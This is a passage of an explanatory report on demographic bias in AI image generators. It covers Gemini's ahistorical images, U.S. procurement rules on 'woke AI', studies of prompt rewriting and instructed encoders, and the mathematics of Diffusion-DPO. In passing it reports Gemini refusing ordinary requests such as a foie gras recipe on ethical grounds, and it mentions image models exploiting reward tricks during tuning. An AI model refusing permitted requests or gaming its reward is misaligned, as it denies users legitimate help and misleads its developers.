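Wan's team also tried to restore the lost accuracy by having a language model work on the prompt before DALL·E 3 received it. Telling the language model to think step by step brought accuracy for race back up to 64.8 percent with the request for diverse groups and 62.9 percent with the other addition. But the model sometimes correctly noted that only men took part in an event, then planned how to change that. Giving it relevant Wikipedia passages worked better, with scores of 68.6 and 69.5 percent, both higher than with the plain prompt.

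That comparison favors the Wikipedia method, because the answers used for scoring also came from Wikipedia, through the same kind of search. Every test case was historical, so a system that stopped varying people altogether would not have lost points, and the scores don't show whether the repaired system would still depict a variety of people when asked for a doctor.

Both image models are now several generations old, and these numbers apply to the technology at the time of the Gemini incident. OpenAI has since added a test for ahistorical images to its evaluations.

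### Whether the goal was wrong

Some critics thought the pictures showed more than a technical error. A column in The New York Times described results like these as "a weird emanation of the A.I.'s underlying worldview". Its best evidence is Gemini's written answers, which an instruction to vary the people in pictures can't explain. Gemini would argue for staying childless but not for having a large family, and it refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras.

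Former Google employees offered a similar explanation. An anonymous former researcher at the AI laboratory Google Brain called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it", according to a Free Press report quoted by Mind Matters (2024).

This reading explains the lopsided refusals better than Google's own account does, but it explains the soldiers less convincingly. It is hard to think of a worldview that calls for a diverse German army in 1943, and the pictures embarrassed people who shared Google's goal as much as those who didn't. They look more like the result of a rule that someone applied without considering where it should stop.

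Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Google fired Mitchell and the team's other leader after a report that warned of similar problems in language generation. In TIME, Mitchell blamed the company's "inexpert strategy", not the attempt to build AI ethically. Mitchell has an obvious stake in that conclusion, but it fits the stated goal, which took history into account from the start. Some critics on social media agreed. One person who posted the images of German soldiers said it was good to portray diversity "in certain cases", and objected only that Gemini did it without nuance.

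Better testing would have caught the problem whichever reading is right. Users found the failures within three weeks by requesting images of some of the best-known groups in history. Even if only one historical prompt in five had gone wrong, a tester who tried 20 would have had a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Either Google didn't try such prompts, or it saw the results and launched anyway. It's unclear from Raghavan's post which happened, but his promise of "extensive testing" before the feature's return suggests that the earlier testing fell short.

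Platformer argued that companies should loosen their chatbots' guardrails because their efforts to avoid embarrassment were eroding users' trust. Looser guardrails would probably have fixed the refusals, but Google would still have had to decide what its image model should show by default. Robertson cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only images of white people, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced images of what looked like people of color. If Google had simply removed its tuning, it would have risked producing similar images again.

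Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis*, asked whether there is any right way to generate fake images of Nazis. The question is fair because an accurate fake could pass for a wartime photograph, while few people would mistake Gemini's soldiers for one.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 order, printed in the Federal Register, opens with three examples of what it calls ideological bias in AI, two of them about images. It says one unnamed "major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches the complaints about Gemini. It says another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for other races. The order attributes the historical errors to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. This is a stronger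 claim than Raghavan's, which was that the tuning missed some cases.

Pictures may have helped to motivate the order, but it covers only language models that generate "natural-language responses to user prompts". This excludes a separate image model like Imagen 2. The order does cover chatbots like Gemini, and if Gemini was rewriting prompts, the rules could have applied to the step that caused the inaccurate images. A single model that both writes and draws, like the one in ChatGPT, is probably covered too, although the order doesn't specify whether "outputs" include pictures. The truthfulness requirement applies to prompts "seeking factual information or analysis", which may or may not include a request for a picture of a Viking.

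It is also unclear whether a developer could keep an instruction to vary people's race. Vendors can satisfy the order's requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing their system prompts, so a published instruction might pass. But the same principle forbids manipulating responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and the order counts changes to racial representation as DEI, so disclosure alone might not be enough.

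The White House budget office issued its guidance on December 11, 2025. The guidance repeats the principle of neutrality but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

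The guidance covers image generators in one sentence of an appendix. Agencies that buy them must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request, and may set stricter requirements if they choose. It includes no test prompts, required level of historical accuracy or rule about who should appear in a picture of a doctor. A vendor could provide every document on the minimum list without the agency ever testing its product by requesting a picture of the Founding Fathers.

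Even for language models, enforcement looks weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them. Agencies must change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though most of the major developers already had contracts. Hickok's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that includes Hickok's own organization had warned the budget office that Grok repeated Holocaust denial talking points, but the government kept expanding its use of the chatbot. If historical accuracy is the standard, repeating those talking points is a more serious failure than depicting a Founding Father as Black.

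In 2026 the rules for government contracts became even less specific to images. Early that year the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general, which would seem to include image generators. By August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

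The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that it covers language models, chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature. That would exclude an image generator sold on its own, unless it relies heavily on a language model. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government can also run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", which partly addresses Hickok's complaint about vendors assessing their own systems. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, so the wording may change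 again.

The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original order. Its memo of October 20, 2026, requires compliance with the White House directives and provides template contract language that enforces the principles by name (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Individual commands and agencies can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. But the information the Pentagon must collect under the memo again concerns language models.

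## Language models that interpret the prompt

When ChatGPT rewrites a prompt for DALL·E 3, it produces ordinary text that a developer can read and check. In several newer image systems, a language model instead processes the user's prompt together with a system prompt, and the image generator works from the numbers the model computes in doing so. Developers often train language models to avoid stereotypes in their answers, but tests so far give little evidence that these systems produce fairer images.

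### From a fixed encoder to an instructed one

Earlier text encoders such as CLIP and T5 take no instructions. Each converts "a botanist" into the same numbers every time. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, while T5 learned from text alone. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's Imagen, reports that people preferred pictures made with T5 to those made with CLIP, especially for how well they fit the prompt.

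The newer systems use models that can also follow instructions. SANA 1.5 uses Google's Gemma 2, FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small, and both Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 use Qwen2.5-VL, which handles images as well as text. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reprints the system prompts of all four. Qwen-Image's prompt includes an instruction to detail the color, shape, size, texture and position of "the objects and background". SANA's includes a request for an "enhanced prompt" and examples, one of which turns a sleeping cat into a fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill. None of the four has a rule about gender or race. The closest is the phrase "diverse crowd" in SANA's example of a busy street.

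In these language models, the numbers that represent each word depend on the words before it, so "a botanist" gets different numbers after a different instruction. The generator can use those numbers directly, so SANA's language model doesn't need to write out the enhanced prompt that its instruction asks for. This step is harder to inspect than DALL·E 3's rewriting because there may be no text to read.

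### More skew in the newer systems

Park and colleagues wrote four prompts for each of 256 occupations, 1,024 in all. The first names only the occupation ("a botanist"), the second adds a trait ("a young botanist"), and the third also adds an activity ("a young botanist is talking with friends"). The fourth is a long description that a small language model wrote from the occupation alone. The researchers ran the prompts through the four systems above and four without an instructed language model (two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of FLUX.1). Each model made ten images per prompt, or 10,240 images.

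Another AI model, Llama 3.2, then labeled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the images. The bias score leaves out any trait the prompt specified and measures how far the labels for the other traits are from equal shares. It runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when everyone falls in one category. With two categories, the score is the difference between their shares, so nine men and one woman score 0.8. With only ten images per prompt, choosing between two categories by coin toss would give a score of about 0.25 on average.

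The systems with a language model had higher average bias scores at all four levels of detail. They also followed the prompts more closely, which Park and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between fairness and faithfulness to the prompt. Scores rose in both groups as prompts became more detailed. Naming one trait seems to strengthen assumptions about the others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

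At least part of the rise at the fourth level needs a different explanation. The language model that wrote the long descriptions sometimes added a gender or an age without being asked. It gave the cab driver "his weathered face" and made the home health aide a woman in her late 40s. The assumed gender or age was then in the prompt for all ten images, whichever image model generated them. This is decent evidence that a language model can introduce stereotypes when it expands a prompt, but it is little evidence about the image models.

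Park and colleagues repeated the scoring for six of the eight models, using other AI models as labelers. GPT-4o's labels matched Llama's in 82 percent of cases and InternVL3's in 91 percent.

| Model | Instructed language model | Bias score, labels by InternVL3 | Bias score, labels by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 |
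| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 |

With InternVL3's labels, both systems that have a language model score above all four that don't, though the averages of the two groups differ by only 0.04. With GPT-4o's labels, FLUX.1 Kontext overtakes SANA. The two versions of FLUX.1 then differ by 0.080, more than the difference of about 0.066 between the group averages. When the team grouped ages differently, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev also scored slightly higher than SANA.

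### Whether the language model is the cause

Besides their text encoders, the two groups differ in training pictures, model size and fine-tuning methods, and any of these could affect who appears. For example, Qwen-Image's fine-tuning on bright, photorealistic pictures could narrow the range of people it shows, even if its language model had no effect.

Other comparisons show how much such differences can matter. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, found that the share of men ranged from 46.7 to 73.3 percent across models, and attributed the spread to design choices. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was less gender-biased on average than its predecessors, but drew slightly more white people than version 1.5. With only four models in each group, differences like these could easily have produced the gap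 that Park and colleagues found.

A better test would train the same generator on the same pictures several times, changing only the text encoder, and then count how often each demographic group appears. *DiT-Air* (2025) trained generators this way with CLIP, T5 and language-model encoders. It compared their image quality and fit to the prompt, but not their demographic balance. CLIP did best on most of the measures.

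Park and colleagues offer more direct evidence from inside the systems. They averaged the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent text) of words such as "man" and "he", and did the same for words such as "woman" and "she". They then measured whether each occupation's embedding was closer to the male or the female average. Removing the system prompt weakened these gender associations but left the embeddings about as similar to the original prompts as before.

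They also had the language model write out text from its internal representation of the prompt. For neutral occupations, this text often included gendered words, but far fewer once they removed the system prompt. The demographic traits in the text matched those in the generated image 64 percent of the time.

The 64 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose 80 percent of the texts and 80 percent of the images show men, the rest show women, and there is no connection between the two. They would still agree on gender in 68 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The 64 percent figure also covers other traits, so its chance level may be lower, but Park and colleagues don't report one. They also describe the decoded text as a diagnostic probe, because not every generator receives such a text.

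The most useful test is to remove the system prompt, and doing so barely reduced the bias in the images. Qwen-Image's average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890, and SANA's from 0.876 to 0.867. SANA's gender score rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. Default system prompts may well contribute something, but nearly all the skew remains without them. The rest must come from the language model itself, the image generator or the data behind them, and the study can't separate these.

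### FairPro

Changing the system prompt could be a good way to reduce bias even if the default prompt adds little. Park and colleagues propose FairPro, a method that writes a new system prompt for each request and leaves the image generator unchanged.

When someone types "a female data engineer", FairPro sends this to the language model already inside the system and prompts it to consider which stereotypes, cultural assumptions or lack of diversity might result. The model uses this analysis to write a new instruction that promotes fairness and diversity, and outputs only that instruction. The system then processes the user's original words with the new instruction in place of the default one, and the generator makes the picture. The engineer should remain a woman, while her age, ethnicity and appearance can vary. The extra step takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5 percent to Qwen-Image's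 running time and 23 percent to SANA's.

| Model and system prompt | Gender | Age | Ethnicity | Appearance | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, default | 0.925 | 0.978 | 0.826 | 0.878 | 0.902 |
| Qwen-Image, none | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.809 | 0.866 | 0.890 |
| Qwen-Image, FairPro | 0.816 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| SANA 1.5, default | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.876 |
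| SANA 1.5, none | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.867 |
| SANA 1.5, FairPro | 0.771 | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.790 |

FairPro did better than removing the system prompt on every trait, but the pictures remained heavily skewed. With only two gender categories, Qwen-Image's gender score would mean that the more common gender made up about 96 percent of a typical set of pictures before FairPro and 91 percent after. The study allowed a third category, which changes these figures somewhat. With GPT-4o's labels, FairPro lowered SANA's score to 0.806, the same as FLUX.1-dev's without any correction.

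The pictures fit their prompts about as well as before. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.877 to 0.874 and SANA's from 0.785 to 0.784. A separate measure of fit, computed on the bare occupation prompts, fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA and didn't change for Qwen-Image.

The researchers also tried using the same fairness instruction for every request. On the bare occupations, this raised Qwen-Image's bias score from 0.859 to 0.880 and SANA's from 0.857 to 0.872. General requests for diversity also backfired in Raza and colleagues' pilot, so tailoring the instruction to the prompt seems to matter.

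Rewriting the user's prompt with the same kind of reasoning barely helped, and Park and colleagues conclude that changing the user's prompt is not enough. But they tested a weak form of rewriting. In their example, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't specify gender or race. OpenAI's 2022 method added a specific word such as "woman" or "Black" and could choose again for each picture. FairPro seems to share the weakness of the vaguer rewrite, since it gives an instruction to be inclusive for each picture but doesn't specify a particular person to draw. This may be why its effect was modest.

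It is also unclear how FairPro would handle the prompts that embarrassed Google. The published instruction asks for "globally inclusive" descriptions and doesn't explicitly tell the model to keep traits that the user specified or that history implies. In the study's examples the model kept the specified traits anyway, as when "a male art teacher" stayed male. A German soldier of 1943 would be harder, because the prompt implies race without stating it. *MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for the safety and trustworthiness of such models, includes a test for this called "overkill fairness", which prompts models for the faces of historical groups. Park and colleagues didn't test FairPro this way, and GenEval wouldn't reveal the problem.

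### Reasoning with the pictures in view

*FairCoT* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2024) checks whether the generated pictures are balanced, which FairPro does not do. It first tells a language model to think step by step and to treat people of different races, genders, religions and ages equally. The model writes prompts, an image model draws the pictures, and CLIP labels the people in them. The system then measures the balance of the whole set by its normalized entropy. It tells the language model to think again until balance stops improving or the pictures no longer fit the occupation well enough.

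The system saves the reasoning that worked and reuses it for similar jobs, so it doesn't need to repeat the loop for every request. For example, it uses reasoning developed for nurses to guide the prompts for doctors, pharmacists and dentists.

Across 20 occupations, this raised the gender entropy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.47 to 0.97, roughly the difference between a 90:10 and a 60:40 split. Entropy for race rose from 0.55 to 0.96, and for age it rose less, from 0.28 to 0.49. In Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, gender entropy rose even more, from 0.25 to 0.98, but the score for fit to the prompt fell from 0.30 to 0.26. DALL·E had no gain in gender entropy on the test occupations because its pictures already scored 0.99.

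These gains look much larger than FairPro's, though the two studies used different models and measures. FairCoT can plan a whole set of pictures, so it can specify a woman in one and a man in the next. Reasoning may matter less than this planning. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for fairness reached 0.96 for gender without any reasoning, although it did worse on race, at 0.74. Al Sahili and colleagues also found that a fixed ethical statement in the prompt could do harm, cutting the racial entropy of Stable Diffusion XL Turbo from 0.38 to 0.08.

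FairCoT's success at balancing religion is questionable because it recognizes religion from clothing such as hijabs and turbans. Labels based on clothing matched human labels of the images 75 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for CLIP alone. But a system that scores better for showing more visible religious dress may replace the omission of religious groups with stereotypes of them. Al Sahili and colleagues acknowledge that clothing doesn't capture religious identity.

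*KG-FairDiff* (2026) adds a stricter check on the text than earlier work. A language model proposes a new prompt using a database of about 1,200 facts on culture and bias, and a second component accepts the prompt only if it lowers a measure of unfairness and keeps the user's meaning.

Simply asking a model to explain itself does less. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) had five models choose an occupation for the person in a photograph, with and without giving reasons. The skew by race and gender was similar either way, although the models together chose "criminal" five times with reasons and eight times without. The models were labeling photographs rather than generating images, so the result only suggests that reasoning doesn't remove bias on its own.

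Constitutional AI, another method used by language-model developers, might apply here. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback replaces much of the human feedback in training. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used the method on a text model, Mistral-7B, and tested the result on a benchmark of social stereotypes. There seems to be no comparable test yet for who appears in generated images. Writing the principle would also be difficult, because "do not stereotype doctors" doesn't specify what any one doctor should look like.

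### Fair answers and skewed pictures

Some newer models use the same network to write text and generate images, which allows a more direct test of whether good behavior in one carries over to the other. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on 50 occupations, with 160 images for each. The gender bias score is the difference between the shares of men and women in the images. The six models scored between 0.83 and 0.90, compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion.

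The researchers also gave the models a blank image and asked for the gender of, say, a firefighter, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Most models still picked a gender fairly consistently. Janus often did not, which is the better response, but its pictures had a gender score of 0.87. If Janus had learned not to assume a firefighter's gender in text, this did not carry over to its images.

Training produced the same split. Liu and colleagues trained one of the models, VILA-U, on a balanced set of pictures they had made. Training it to describe the pictures barely changed the gender bias of the pictures it generated, from 0.89 to 0.83, while training it to generate them from neutral prompts lowered the score to 0.27. A third method, based on preference tuning, penalized the model for assigning different probabilities to pictures of men and women, and lowered the score to 0.25. Neither of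 the last two methods reduced racial bias, which stayed at about 0.5. An explicit request for diversity lowered the gender score only to 0.56.

Liu and colleagues trace most of the skew to the language-model part of VILA-U. Unlike the language models Park and colleagues discuss, this part generates the image piece by piece, so it has learned from pictures as well as text. The finding shows that most of the skew arises before the last step, which turns the pieces into a finished image. It doesn't support Park and colleagues, because the skew could have come from the pictures rather than the language training.

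Content safety has a similar gap between text and images. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with 6,802 requests designed to produce harmful text or images, and reports that nearly all of them were less safe when producing images. Between 26 and 35 percent of GPT-5's responses were harmful in each of the four image tasks, compared with 6 to 13 percent in each of the three text tasks. On written requests alone, images were less safe than text for 11 of the 12 models tested on both. When all the tasks are averaged, this falls to 9 of 12.

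The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Lee and colleagues used one set of harmful scenarios for the image tasks and another for the text tasks. The image requests may have been harder to handle safely. For Gemini 2.5, the text and the pictures also came from different models. The way the two commercial systems refused is more informative. In the text tasks, the models sometimes wrote the refusal themselves, and GPT-5 usually did so when it refused. In the image tasks, every refusal came from a block elsewhere in the system.

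### What safe completions reward

OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 is the best evidence that training a language model can improve pictures. In the test, 6.7 percent of images broke the rules in thinking mode, compared with 22.0 percent in standard mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to a training method called safe completions.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how the method works for text. Older safety training taught a model either to comply with a request or to refuse it. Safe completions instead teach it to give as much help as the rules allow, for example by offering general information in place of dangerous instructions. During reinforcement learning, one model scores how safe the answer is, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

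r = h × s

Safe-completion training gives no reward for a helpful answer that seriously breaks the rules, or for a safe but useless one. Yuan and colleagues tested this method by comparing two versions of a text model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completions was safer on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe as the other version on the rest.

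The image test had no such control. Thinking mode also adds reasoning, web search and other tools, which may account for some of the improvement. The benefit to users was also smaller than the difference between the two percentages. After OpenAI's filters were applied, 99.2 percent of attempts in thinking mode had a safe outcome, compared with 99.1 percent in standard mode.

Even if safe completions caused the whole improvement, the result would be weak evidence about fair representation, which OpenAI's card doesn't test. *Ethical-Lens* (2024), a system for making open image models safer, already treated harmful content and bias as separate problems. A model can respond to a request for a gory picture by drawing something milder, but a request for a picture of a doctor needs no milder version, and refusing it wouldn't help anyone.

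Like an ordinary reward model, the reward also scores one answer at a time, so it cannot penalize a lack of variety across answers. Ten well-made pictures of white male doctors would each get the highest score.

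## Diffusion-DPO: preference training moved from text to images

Preference tuning retrains the image generator, unlike rewritten prompts and new system prompts, which leave it unchanged. In 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted one version, direct preference optimization (DPO), from language models to diffusion models, keeping most of its mathematics. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, produces pictures that people like better. Its formula also shows why the method doesn't balance who appears in those pictures and can easily make a skew worse.

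### Pairs of answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start with a language model that writes two answers to the same prompt and a person who picks the better one. They assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

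Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent.

The older method, reinforcement learning with a reward model, penalizes the language model for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training. The penalty is subtracted from the reward model's score and equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the reference.

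The best possible compromise between score and penalty has a simple form. Each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Turned around, this means that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of its gain in probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The shared term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, by minimizing this loss:

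L = −E[ log σ( β log( p_θ(y_w|c) / p_ref(y_w|c) ) − β log( p_θ(y_l|c) / p_ref(y_l|c) ) ) ]

In this formula, c is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. p_θ is an answer's probability under the model being trained, which has parameters θ, and p_ref is its probability under the reference model. E is the average over all pairs. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Training puts the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could severely degrade the model. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue.

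### From probabilities to denoising errors

The DPO loss requires the probability of a finished answer. This is easy to compute for a language model, which gives each word a probability, because multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. A diffusion model, however, can reach the same picture from static along countless paths. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains that the picture's probability is a sum over all of these paths, which nobody can calculate.

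*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retraces the three moves Diffusion-DPO uses to avoid the sum. First, it penalizes drift in whole paths instead of finished pictures. This still limits drift in the pictures, because they can't drift further than the paths do. Second, the paths that lead to a given picture are unknown, so it approximates them by adding noise to that picture, as in ordinary diffusion training. Third, it compares the two models' probabilities for each step on a path by comparing how accurately they predict the noise, which works because each step follows a bell curve of known width.

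In practice, training takes a preferred and a rejected picture, adds noise to both, and has both the model in training and the frozen reference predict the noise. For each picture, let D be the change in error relative to the reference:

D = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ, c, t)‖²

The loss is then

L = −E[ log σ( −β T ω(λₜ) (D_w − D_l) ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_w, D_l | D for the preferred (winning) and the rejected (losing) picture |
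| c | The prompt |
| t, T | A randomly chosen noise step, and the total number of steps |
| ε | The noise that training adds to the picture |
| xₜ | The picture with the noise for step t |
| ε_θ, ε_ref | The noise predictions of the model in training and of the frozen reference |
| ‖…‖² | The squared size of the difference, which serves as the error |
| λₜ, ω(λₜ) | The ratio of signal to noise at step t, and a weight that depends on it (often constant) |
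| β | The strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference |
| σ, E | The function σ defined above, and the average over pairs, steps and noise |

Suppose both models start with an error of 0.1000 on each picture. After some training, the trained model's error is 0.0998 on the preferred picture and 0.1001 on the rejected one, so D_w − D_l is −0.0003. Li and colleagues combine β, T and ω into a single factor, which they set to 2,000 when tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their own variant. With that factor, the input to σ is 0.6 and its output is about 0.65, up from 0.5 at the start, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44.

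The loss depends only on the difference between D_w and D_l, so training can lower it by making the model worse at both pictures, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem. Plain DPO increased the error on rejected pictures and often damaged the model, so the team added terms to the loss that limit the error on both pictures.

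### The 2023 results and current practice

Wallace's team tuned Stable Diffusion XL on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated pictures. Excluding ties, the collection has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. According to Lamba and colleagues, the tuned model improved on both the original and a larger version with an extra refinement stage in visual appeal and fit to the prompt. Training on choices made by an AI model worked about as well as training on choices made by people.

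Li and colleagues later scored the released models with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human ratings. Diffusion-DPO raised Stable Diffusion XL's average score on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.51 to 0.76, while supervised fine-tuning on the same collection raised it only to 0.58. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 started at −0.15 and improved more with fine-tuning, which raised it to 0.50, than with Diffusion-DPO, which raised it to 0.08. Many of the collection's pictures came from a newer model, so imitating them was probably enough to improve the older one.

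*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) still called Diffusion-DPO a widely adopted baseline, and developers of larger models use close relatives of it. For *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, annotators marked the best and worst of several pictures made from the same prompt. *NextStep-1* (2025) describes a model that generates images piece by piece, like a language model, and that its developers also tuned with DPO. Baidu used DPO to match people's aesthetic preferences and found that a few steps were enough when the base model was already strong. For a separate model that scores beauty, Baidu's annotators had a single criterion: "which one do you think looks more aesthetically pleasing?"

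Some developers now prefer reinforcement learning with explicit scores. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning Alibaba's newer model with GRPO, which compares the scores of several pictures made for the same prompt. One reward model scores how well a picture fits the prompt, and another scores its aesthetic quality. A third, used for portraits, scores facial attractiveness and the realism of skin and hair. Tuning raised the model's score on a public leaderboard by 78 points, which by the usual formula means it would win about 61 percent of votes against the untuned version.

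In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes comparing pictures from more than 100 image models. When they tuned FLUX.2-dev on that reward alone, the score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. They added checklists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture includes everything the user requested, and detectors that cancel the reward for known tricks. This combination gained 69 points. Like DPO, these rewards score a picture by itself or against one other picture.

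### What tuning does to a 60:40 split

DPO for images aims at the same compromise between score and drift as DPO for text. The ideal tuned model is

p*(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) · exp( r(x,c) / β )

where x is a picture, r(x,c) is its score for the prompt c, and ∝ means "proportional to", because the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to add up to 1. Researchers call this a tilted distribution, since it keeps the reference model's probabilities but tilts them towards high scores.

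Suppose the base model draws men in 60 percent of its pictures for some prompt and women in the rest, and every picture of a man scores Δ higher than every picture of a woman. Tuning then multiplies the odds of getting a man by e^(Δ/β). The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. If Δ equals β, they are multiplied by 2.718 and rise to 4.08, or about 80 percent men. If Δ equals 2β, they rise to 11.08, or about 92 percent men.

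With no gap, the odds stay at 1.5 and the model still draws 60 percent men. So raters who never let gender affect their choices would leave the skew unchanged. Real preference data may not be that neutral, since *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) reports gender bias in image reward models.

To reach an even split, images of women must score enough higher than images of men to cancel the starting odds. For starting odds of 1.5, the gap has to be −β log 1.5, or −0.405β. If the base model draws 90 percent men, the starting odds are 9 and the gap has to be −2.197β. The table applies the same gap to three prompts with different starting odds.

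| Men before tuning | Gap of 2β | Gap of β | No gap | Gap of −0.405β | Gap of −2.197β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 86% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 45% | 23% | 10% | 7% | 1% |

No column shows a balanced result in more than one row. A bonus for women large enough to balance the pictures of engineers would nearly eliminate men from the pictures of nurses, where they were already rare. A fixed score per image therefore can't balance many prompts at once.

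A developer could set a different gap for each prompt, because r depends on the prompt as well as the picture. But the right gap depends on what the base model draws, so the developer would first have to measure that for every prompt and every new base model. A second round of tuning also needs new gaps. If the balanced model becomes the reference and the developer applies the −0.405β bonus again, the share of men falls to 40 percent.

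Small tastes can also have large effects. The gap in scores determines how people vote, and β determines how strongly the votes move the model. If β is 0.1, a gap of β means that raters choose the picture of the man in only 52.5 percent of pairs that are otherwise equal. Nobody would notice such a preference in a single rater, yet the ideal tuned model would go from 60 to 80 percent men. (The β in an image paper can't be put into this calculation directly. Baidu sets it to 0.05, while Li and colleagues' figure of 2,000 includes other factors.)

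The most skewed prompts also provide the least evidence about raters' gender preferences. If the base model draws men 60 percent of the time, 48 percent of random pairs for that prompt show one man and one woman. That share falls to 18 percent when the model draws men 90 percent of the time, and to 2 percent when it draws them 99 percent of the time. The other pairs show two people of the same gender, so choosing between them can't express a preference between men and women.

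This arithmetic assumes that every picture falls into one of two categories and that training reaches the ideal model. Real training uses a limited set of pairs, optimizes an approximation and usually stops early, so actual shifts could be much smaller. The fixed gap is the least realistic assumption, because pictures within each group differ in quality. Suppose all the pictures of men score 0, while half the pictures of women score β and the other half −β. The averages are equal, but tuning moves the share of men from 60 to 49 percent, because the exponential raises the weight of the best pictures more than it lowers the weight of the worst. Equal average scores therefore don't guarantee that the mix stays the same, and they don't move it towards any particular target.

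### Why balance belongs to a set

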